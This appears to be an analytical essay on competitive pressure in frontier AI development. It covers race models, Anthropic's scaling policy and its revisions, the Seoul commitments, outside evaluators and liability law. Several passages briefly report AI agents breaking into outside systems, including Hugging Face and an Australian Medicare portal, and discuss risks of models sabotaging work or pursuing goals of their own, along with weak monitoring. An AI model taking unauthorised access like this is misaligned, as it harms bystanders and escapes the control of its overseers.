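In this model, less enmity always makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut precautions. When every team knows all capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

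However, adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, moving from two teams to five cuts it from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams gamble here, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The model assumes that there is one finishing line, that each developer chooses its level of safety once, and that only the winner's carelessness does harm. This doesn't fit an industry in which companies release models every few weeks and any company's test can go wrong. The percentages also depend on the values chosen for *µ* and *e*, which nobody has measured. The model is more useful for showing whether each factor raises or lowers the risk than for estimating how large the risk is.

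### More companies, and one company that holds back

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that more competitors mean more danger. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. They assumed that firms place enormous value on reaching AGI first, that an unsafe AGI might cause a catastrophe that harms every firm, and that money spent on speed can't also pay for safety. In their model, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed as the number of firms rises.

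When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, all of them keep racing, even though each expects that reaching AGI would harm it more than help it. Asked why, Dziuda says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, "Because other firms are racing." A firm that drops out would still suffer in a catastrophe caused by another firm, so it may as well try to win. This reasoning applies the replaceability argument of Glover's weapons scientist to a whole industry.

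Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they make it safer only when there are fewer firms than the same critical number. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a market with only a few developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a firm can sometimes help everyone, itself included, by credibly committing to go more slowly, because its competitors then slow down too.

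The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much one company's restraint would achieve. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Three laboratories divide their computing power among research, safety and customers. The first to finish is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them wipes out all three. Gan took the starting point from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

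If a rule slowed all three laboratories together, they would accept another month's delay whenever it reduced the danger by at least *r*, the cost of waiting for their profits. A laboratory deciding alone would accept the delay only if it reduced the danger by at least *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *N* is the number of laboratories, *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term is *Nr* because each laboratory counts only one *N*th of the danger it adds, and the second reflects the incentive to win the prize. With Gan's values, laboratories under the common rule would accept a month's delay if it reduced cumulative danger by at least 0.25 percentage points, while a racing laboratory would require a reduction of at least 8.3 points.

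Under the common rule, the period lengthens to 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%. If only one laboratory slows to the same pace, the other two cut research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%, about 27% of the reduction under the common rule. Gan also found that rivals may respond to a small slowdown by speeding up if the prize is small compared with what each laboratory would keep anyway, so the hopeful result about credible commitments does not always hold.

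The voluntary accord of September 2026 would not slow this race, because it leaves each company free to choose its own speed. Audits might lead companies to do more safety work, but in the model the companies use some of the added safety to go faster. Raising safety work from 5% to 25% of computing power lowers the risk from 75% to 54% when the companies race, and to 4% when a common rule also limits their speed.

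Gan assumes that laboratories put half their computing power into research and chose *κ* to produce that result. The calculation shows that impatience and shared danger could not by themselves explain racing this hard, so the prize would have to matter a great deal. How much the common rule helps also depends on how dangerous AI is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the rule lowers it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

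### Does a greater danger stop the race?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which companies don't slow down, however large the potential catastrophe. In its model, the harm from failure is part of every company's payoff. A company suffers that harm whether it wins or loses the race, so the harm doesn't affect its decision, and each company races as if the risk were not there.

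*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a different result, because in its model a firm can reduce the danger by slowing down. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, and each can see how far the other has got. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate *g*, where 1 is a firm's top speed. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's progress exceeds safety knowledge, and it would end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*.

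The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is roughly the rate of disaster the firms would face if they raced:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), both firms race, and both earn more that way than they would by keeping pace with safety.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and both firms prefer pacing.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

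With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. An effective hazard of 0.9 therefore puts the firms in something like the assurance game. At a hazard of 0.3 they face no dilemma, because they prefer to race and don't need protection from each other. The public might still want them to stop, since the firms count only their own lost profits.

The firms can also hide their progress. If a model stays secret for some time before release, a firm can break an agreement and build a lasting lead before its rival responds. In part of the middle range, a long enough period of secrecy makes pacing impossible to sustain even though both firms would prefer it, much as in the prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh suggested that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this period.

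This seems to contradict the finding that more information makes races more dangerous, but teams can use the information differently in the two cases. In the 2013 model, each team chooses once, so learning that a rival is close can only push it to take risks. When firms choose repeatedly, they can punish a rival for speeding up, but only if they can see it doing so.

### Is the race overstated?

All these models assume that developers have a strong reason to be first, and critics have questioned that assumption. One objection is Zuckerberg's point that customers reward safety. Askell and colleagues accepted much of this for customers who can tell safe products from unsafe ones, and noted that accidents also damage a company's reputation and can lead to lawsuits. Insurers could add to the pressure by charging careless companies more. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early,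 yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety.

Askell and colleagues thought drug companies were careful because regulation, liability and customers together had made carelessness expensive. They expected these pressures to be weaker for AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and many of the victims may be bystanders, as in the Hugging Face breach. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt it, it has little extra financial reason to prevent one a hundred times worse. Very large harms may also exceed what an insurer can pay.

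Some critics accept that companies feel pressure to hurry but doubt that it makes AI development much faster than society should want. They argue that developers receive a large share of both the benefits and the risks, and that export controls, tariffs and regulation already slow development down. They are right that a race isn't necessarily too fast. But a developer that gets slightly ahead may gain the whole market while adding only a little to a danger that everyone bears, so it can have a large incentive to hurry even when the added risk to itself is small.

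The critics argued that if developers really wanted everyone to slow down, they would be lobbying for it while they raced, and the critics saw no sign of such lobbying. There is more sign of it now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for coordinated limits on the speed of AI progress, with government support, but the only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was admitting outside evaluators. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported support from the heads of two rival companies.

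Developers' requests for common rules are ambiguous evidence, though. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. Bueno de Mesquita has pointed out that firms can want common rules for ordinary commercial reasons, since the rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. That would still be a collective action problem, even if no one were public-spirited.

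In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts objected to comparing AI development to an arms race. A country that gets ahead in an arms race can expect to win, but if developers lose control of a powerful AI, none of them wins, and rushing may be the losing move. If she is right, developers would gain less from racing alone than they think. Correcting their beliefs could move them from the prisoner's dilemma to the assurance game without any change in the law. This would not sway a developer that understood the argument but thought the risk was small.

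Even when developers are racing, regulation does not always help. Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts argued in *To Regulate or Not* (2020) that private and public interests conflict only under some combinations of risk and timing. If developers can reach dominance soon, those who ignore safety tend to win, and rules can help when the risk is high enough. If dominance is a long way off, society would gain under some conditions from developers taking more risks, and compulsory caution would then do harm.

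*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses Domingos and Han's version of a related game, in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development over an unknown number of rounds. A safe round costs money and adds 1 to a company's progress, while an unsafe round adds 1.5. The company that is ahead at the end wins the prize but may then suffer a setback, which becomes more likely with each unsafe round it has played. A single unsafe round is enough to beat a rival that is always safe. Because only the winner can suffer the setback, a company has more reason to be careful in this race than in one where its carelessness mostly endangers others.

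### How to tell which game developers are in

The best evidence for whether developers are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma would be how a developer acts when it is confident that its rivals are holding back. In an assurance game it holds back too, while in a prisoner's dilemma it speeds up. An agreement with good inspection but no penalties would therefore be a useful experiment. If the companies kept to it when they could see that their rivals were doing the same, the problem was mostly a lack of trust. If one of them raced ahead despite knowing that the others had slowed, solving the problem would take more than trust. Companies' behavior under pressure so far is weaker evidence, because they rarely knew what their rivals were doing.

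A second kind of evidence concerns how much a head start is worth, which researchers could study by tracking whether the first company to release a more capable model keeps its customers after others catch up. Gan's baseline assumes that a one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. If customers switch easily, the true figure is lower and racing alone brings less advantage. RAND, an American research organisation, has modelled the same question for two competing economies and warned that a government can overreact to a temporary lead or fail to see that an early one will last.

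Developers' own estimates of the danger also matter, particularly those they use in private when deciding how fast to go. A company that thinks the risk is very low may be happy to race, and its payoffs then fit neither of the small games. A leading company that supports a rule freezing everyone's position might be protecting its lead, so its support for a rule that let rivals catch up would be stronger evidence that it wants to be careful.

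Developers may face different payoffs. Suppose A has the payoffs of the assurance game and B has those of the prisoner's dilemma. B races whatever A does, so A races too, because it would rather have 2 than 1. A would slow down if B did, but an observer who saw both racing might conclude that neither wanted to. A penalty of 1.5 for racing, applied only to B, would make B restrain itself, and A would then do the same without a penalty.

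## Have developers kept their promises to restrain themselves?

Scientists have agreed to stop work on a risky technology at least once. In July 1974 eleven researchers led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. They worried that altered gut bacteria might escape and infect people, so they asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and splicing DNA from animal viruses into DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

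The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 around 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous. They continued to defer the most hazardous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned their advice into guidelines for the laboratories it funded. Berg later wrote that everyone had observed the moratorium, although many scientists disliked it.

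The promise was fairly easy to keep. Only a few laboratories had mastered the technique, and academic biologists earn credit by publishing, so a secret experiment would have brought little reward. Public funders could cut off anyone who cheated. Scientists also lost little by waiting, because Berg's group had called for a meeting early the next year and nobody yet had a product to sell.

These conditions didn't last. Genentech, the first big company in the field, opened in 1976. The next year a university laboratory in San Francisco that was racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH had certified it. Scientists had recently kept a purely voluntary rule, but this laboratory broke one backed by the main funder, probably because scientists now had more to gain. In 2008 Berg warned in *Nature* that the Asilomar approach comes too late once company scientists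 dominate a field. Frontier AI developers are few, like the laboratories of 1974, but they depend on private money, have customers and keep much of their research secret.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

AI companies make most of their promises of restraint in safety frameworks, which are published policies that set out the safeguards required for each dangerous capability. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, the central promise was that Anthropic would pause development and release if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In May 2025 the company still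 called its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

The promise always had an exception. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy, from October 2024, widened the exception to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic used the exception, it would have to invest heavily in making the case for regulation to the US government. As Williams and Freund point out, the exception made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. But it was in a footnote, and many people took the pause to be binding.

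Anthropic followed most of its own procedures. In a review of the first year, it listed a few minor lapses, such as finishing a round of tests three days late and leaving out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Part of its remedy for the late tests, though, was to extend the permitted interval between tests from three months to six.

A change Anthropic made in May 2025 is harder to judge. The company stopped requiring its third level of security to protect models from theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at that level. Anthropic argued that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk. That may well be right, but a company that writes its own standard can always change it just before having to meet it.

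The same difficulty arose on a larger scale in February 2026. One of Anthropic's thresholds applied to any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy and replaced the threshold with a much higher one.

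Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it reached, by its own reckoning, the point at which it would have had to do so. Whether that counts as breaking the promise depends on what people thought they had been promised. Someone who read the policy as the company's current plan has little to complain about, but someone who took a job there believing the company would have to stop at a certain point has more.

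### The policy since February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. The company blamed the change on a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful ones could no longer carry out useful research on safety. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

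Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will keep its existing protections against people seeking help to make chemical or biological weapons. It had committed to making security for more capable models strong enough to stop state-backed thieves from stealing the weights, but now makes this a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic also promised two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that it intends to reach but does not treat as hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, gives the company's assessment of the danger from its models and its reasons for going ahead.

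Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In May it revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, was still the latest listed when Anthropic updated the policy's web page on 2 December.

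The July version, also titled Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains a new definition of the point at which AI has automated AI research. Anthropic will consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It will also do so if overall AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. If AI tools merely make up for a slowdown with other causes, the threshold is not crossed. Anthropic calls a model past this threshold "highly capable", and its strongest remaining promises apply only to such models. They are in Appendix A, which covers three situations:

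| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
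| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The promise in the second row suits a developer in an assurance game, which will be careful if it can see that its rivals are. But Appendix A contains no promise for the case that first worried Anthropic, in which a careless rival is close behind. The first row may rarely apply, because Amodei has written that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but outsiders cannot hold it to that statement of intent.

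### Was Anthropic right to drop the pause?

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to favour it on balance. They thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because doing so would no longer break a public commitment. A company that stopped work at real cost would also have sent a credible signal of danger, which might have moved governments to act. A Risk Report in which a company admits to high risk but justifies release will attract much less attention. They also feared other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without offering anything in return.

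Williams and Freund begin their defence with the three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, but it believed this would mean falling behind and losing its influence on safety. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, but it would then have been tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks. They preferred the last option because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also accepted a version of Anthropic's argument that a company has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so would oblige it to take very burdensome steps.

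Honesty is a good reason to drop a promise that nobody means to honour, but it does less to excuse the years in which Anthropic let people think the pause was firmer than it was. Anthropic also had more than three options. Williams and Freund themselves suggest that it could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. A company can keep such promises whatever its rivals do, so the collective action problem is no reason not to make them.

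So far Anthropic has kept its commitments under the weaker policy, at least those that are easy to check. It published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it recorded meeting one goal on 6 October, nearly three months early. The goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic had said it was only moderately confident of success, so the goal wasn't trivial. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and meeting it didn't require the company to delay any release.

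### The Seoul commitments and other companies

Other developers besides Anthropic also promised to stop. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. The signatories included Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

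By Williams and Freund's count, twelve companies had frameworks a year after the deadline. Publishing a document was the easiest thing the twenty signatories had agreed to do, and at least eight had failed to do it. xAI published a draft on time but missed its own May 2025 deadline for the final version, which it released that August. The same month, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without prompt details of its safety testing. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The Seoul text contains no penalty and names nobody to settle such a dispute.

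Among the companies that did publish frameworks, the largest had already made their restraint depend on their rivals. In its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, OpenAI promised to release only models that it rated no higher than "medium" risk with safeguards in place, and to stop developing any that it still rated "critical". In April 2025 it added that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and warned in the February 2025 version that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic's change in 2026 was therefore less of a break with the industry than it seemed.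 But Anthropic now starts with weaker requirements and tightens them if its rivals are careful, while OpenAI starts with strict ones that it may relax if a rival is careless. Anthropic is therefore bound to less when it knows little about its rivals.

OpenAI also made a promise unrelated to stopping. In July 2023 it said that over four years it would give 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later, after both leaders had resigned, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. OpenAI could have kept this promise without any competitor's agreement, although competition for chips inside the company presumably made this harder.

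### Restraint that cost something

Developers have sometimes held back to their own disadvantage. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to produce disinformation. Two young researchers published a copy of similar size that August, and OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 and, by its own account, kept it back partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Both companies held back for several months, but another developer's release largely defeated the purpose.

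Anthropic, which had held a defence contract worth up to $200 million, got into a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude. The company wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work, including work for other contractors. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon soon after Anthropic's talks collapsed.

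The dispute is still in the courts. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and *The Next Web* reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted in November that the ruling still stood. According to the firm, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was itself a security risk.

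That reasoning is awkward for the individual responsibility view, because the government penalised a developer partly for having control over what it had built. The case is also good evidence that a company can stick to a limit even when that loses it money. However, the pressure came from a customer with the power to punish, so the refusal is weak evidence of how the same company would respond to a rival about to overtake it.

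A better test of restraint under competitive pressure came in November 2026. Lotz reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

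These steps count against the idea that no developer will ever slow down alone. In Gan's race model, a laboratory racing for the prize would accept even a month's delay only if it made catastrophe much less likely. Either Anthropic thinks the extra weeks greatly reduce the risk, or it cares about something besides the prize, or delay hurts it less than the model assumes. Outsiders can't easily tell which. They don't know when training would otherwise have begun, and pausing releases doesn't stop a company from using its new models internally, where they can speed up its research. The 14-day wait does address internal use, but two weeks is short and Anthropic calls the arrangement experimental.

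OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so the delay need not have slowed its work. On the day Altman spoke, *The New York Times* revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

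### Asking for a joint slowdown

If slowing down alone achieves little, careful developers can ask for everyone to slow down. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let developers pause together. *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees signed in July, likewise asked only for the means to slow down. Someone could sign it while doubting that a slowdown is necessary today, which helps explain why it drew so many signatures, but those signatures did not commit any company to anything.

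Amodei took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators, coordinated limits on speed, common safety standards, and for democratic governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. He said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two would be very useful. He said he changed his mind because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

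Critics see self-interest in such appeals, and Amodei mentions accusations of hype and "regulatory capture", a company shaping the rules to suit itself. His second essay came out less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, and a reputation for safety helps a company sell to cautious businesses. But some of his proposals fit this explanation poorly. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than the federal government, and he opposes weakening the existing law that lets victims sue. A company that mainly wanted predictable rules would be more likely to ask for a single national law that shielded it from stricter state laws and lawsuits.

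A deeper objection concerns Anthropic's whole strategy, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and rivals copy it to compete for staff and customers. He tells recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in that practice. He admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the field.

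Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races, one to improve safety practices and one to build more powerful systems. He believes its best practices are still far from good enough. If so, rivals who copy them while also racing to build more powerful systems leave everyone worse off. He adds that Amodei concedes the method works to some extent from second place, which weakens the case for trying to lead. He also suspects that some recruits name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Amodei's evidence is his own recollection of what recruits and rivals did, so it can't settle the matter. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 partly supports Amodei, but the spread of exceptions for careless rivals partly supports Mowshowitz.

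### Can anyone make these promises credible?

If two developers each promise to slow down once the other does, both can keep their promises without ever slowing down. They need a shared signal to stop at the same time.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They all resume once they have analysed the danger and put adequate precautions in place. The paper describes four ways to organise this, from weakest to strongest: developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, hire a single auditor to test everyone's models, or be legally required to test and pause.

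The scheme removes much of the disadvantage of reporting a dangerous result, since the developer that reports it no longer stops alone. Developers would still be tempted to test less thoroughly, because one that finds nothing can carry on. Developers outside the agreement could carry on too. Competition law is another obstacle, since rivals that agree to hold back a product look much like a cartel. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. The voluntary version might be enough in the assurance game, provided each developer could see that the others had stopped, but only a version with penalties would work in a prisoner's dilemma.

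Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees, so that they could verify that a company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In its October 2026 post *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given such access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

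METR's October review of part of Anthropic's August Risk Report shows why access matters. Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

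METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which gives the industry something close to the single auditor that Alaga and Schuett described. METR could in principle tell each company whether the other was keeping a promise to slow down, if both allowed it to share what it saw. It could also supply some of the evidence about competitors that Anthropic needs before the promises in Appendix A take effect, such as confirmation that a company had waited 14 days before using a new model for research.

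Evaluators can make it harder for a company to break a promise secretly, but they can't stop it from withdrawing the promise openly, as Anthropic did in February 2026. METR works at Anthropic at the company's invitation, whereas bank supervisors have legal authority. The outside audits in the White House accord of September 2026 are also voluntary. Anthropic plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Unless that framework limits Anthropic's freedom to revise it, evaluators will be able to report whether the company is following its current policy, but not whether it will keep the policy when following it becomes expensive.

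## What can liability and regulation add, and where do they fail?

A developer can withdraw its own promise when keeping it becomes expensive, but not a law. Liability law makes a developer pay for harm after it happens, while regulation sets requirements beforehand. Liability fits the individual responsibility view better because it leaves decisions to the developer and only makes bad ones more expensive. Jensen Huang relied on liability in his argument for self-government.

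### When is liability enough?

The economist Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared the two systems on four points: whether the firm or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might do, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Liability suits a shopkeeper with a wet floor, who knows the floor better than any official does and can pay for a customer's broken wrist. The customer knows whom to sue, and posting an inspector in every shop would cost too much. Regulation is better suited to a factory that leaks a slow-acting poison, because the victims may fall ill decades later without knowing which factory was to blame.

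Catastrophic harm from AI is more like the factory case than the shop case. Developers know their own models best, which favours liability. But no developer has seen an AI catastrophe, and a regulator that collected incident reports from every company could notice patterns that no single company could see. Developers therefore have a smaller knowledge advantage over a regulator than the shopkeeper has.

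A major weakness of liability is that the company responsible may be unable to pay for the harm. Anthropic warned investors in its share sale prospectus that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If insurers couldn't cover the loss, a single company probably couldn't either.

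Developers may also escape liability. If terrorists make a weapon with a model's help, a court may put most of the blame on the terrorists. If they used an altered copy of an open-weight model, nobody may be able to tell which model it was. Nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone. Some victims don't know they have been harmed. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

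Liability normally costs less than regulation, because courts act only after an accident while inspectors have to check careful and careless firms alike. The saving matters less for frontier AI because there are few developers to inspect. Even an expensive inspectorate would cost little compared with what these companies spend on chips.

### A firm that cannot pay for the harm

A firm may neglect safety because it can't lose more than it owns. Suppose an accident would do $200 billion of harm, the firm is worth $20 billion, and each $1 billion it spends on safety halves the chance of an accident.

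| Spending on safety | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Expected payment by the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 6% | $12 billion | $1.2 billion |
| $1 billion | 3% | $6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| $2 billion | 1.5% | $3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| $3 billion | 0.75% | $1.5 billion | $0.15 billion |
| $4 billion | 0.375% | $0.75 billion | $0.075 billion |

Society does best if the firm spends $3 billion, since each of the first three billions prevents more than $1 billion of expected harm and a fourth would prevent less. But the first billion saves the firm only $0.6 billion in expected payments, so a firm that cares only about money spends nothing and leaves the risk at 6%, when spending $3 billion would cut it to 0.75%.

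Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. But a firm worth $50 billion would spend $1 billion, because that would cut its expected payment from $3 billion to $1.5 billion. Some frontier developers are worth far more than that, but their worth matters only relative to the harm they could cause, and some of the harms their own executives warn about have no upper limit.

### Punitive damages for near misses

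Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims. Weil proposed charging developers for that risk earlier, when they cause smaller harms that they can pay for. If the same carelessness could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to reflect that risk.

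In the example above, the firm would leave $180 billion of a $200 billion disaster unpaid. Suppose the same faults cause, on average, 30 minor incidents for every disaster, each doing $100 million of damage. If courts added $6 billion in punitive damages to each minor incident, the firm's expected punitive damages would equal the expected disaster damage it would leave unpaid, because 30 times $6 billion is $180 billion. The firm would still pay the other $20 billion if a disaster happened. If safety spending reduces minor incidents and disasters by the same proportion, the firm would now choose to spend the right amount, $3 billion.

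Courts would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, which is difficult, but a rough estimate could still do a lot of good. If a court mistakenly set the punitive damages at $3 billion, half the correct figure, the firm would still spend $2 billion on safety rather than nothing.

American law is a more immediate obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil's plan would require them to do so without either. The US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and $6 billion in punitive damages for a $100 million harm would be 60 times. Legislators could remove the need to prove malice or recklessness, but the constitutional limit would remain.

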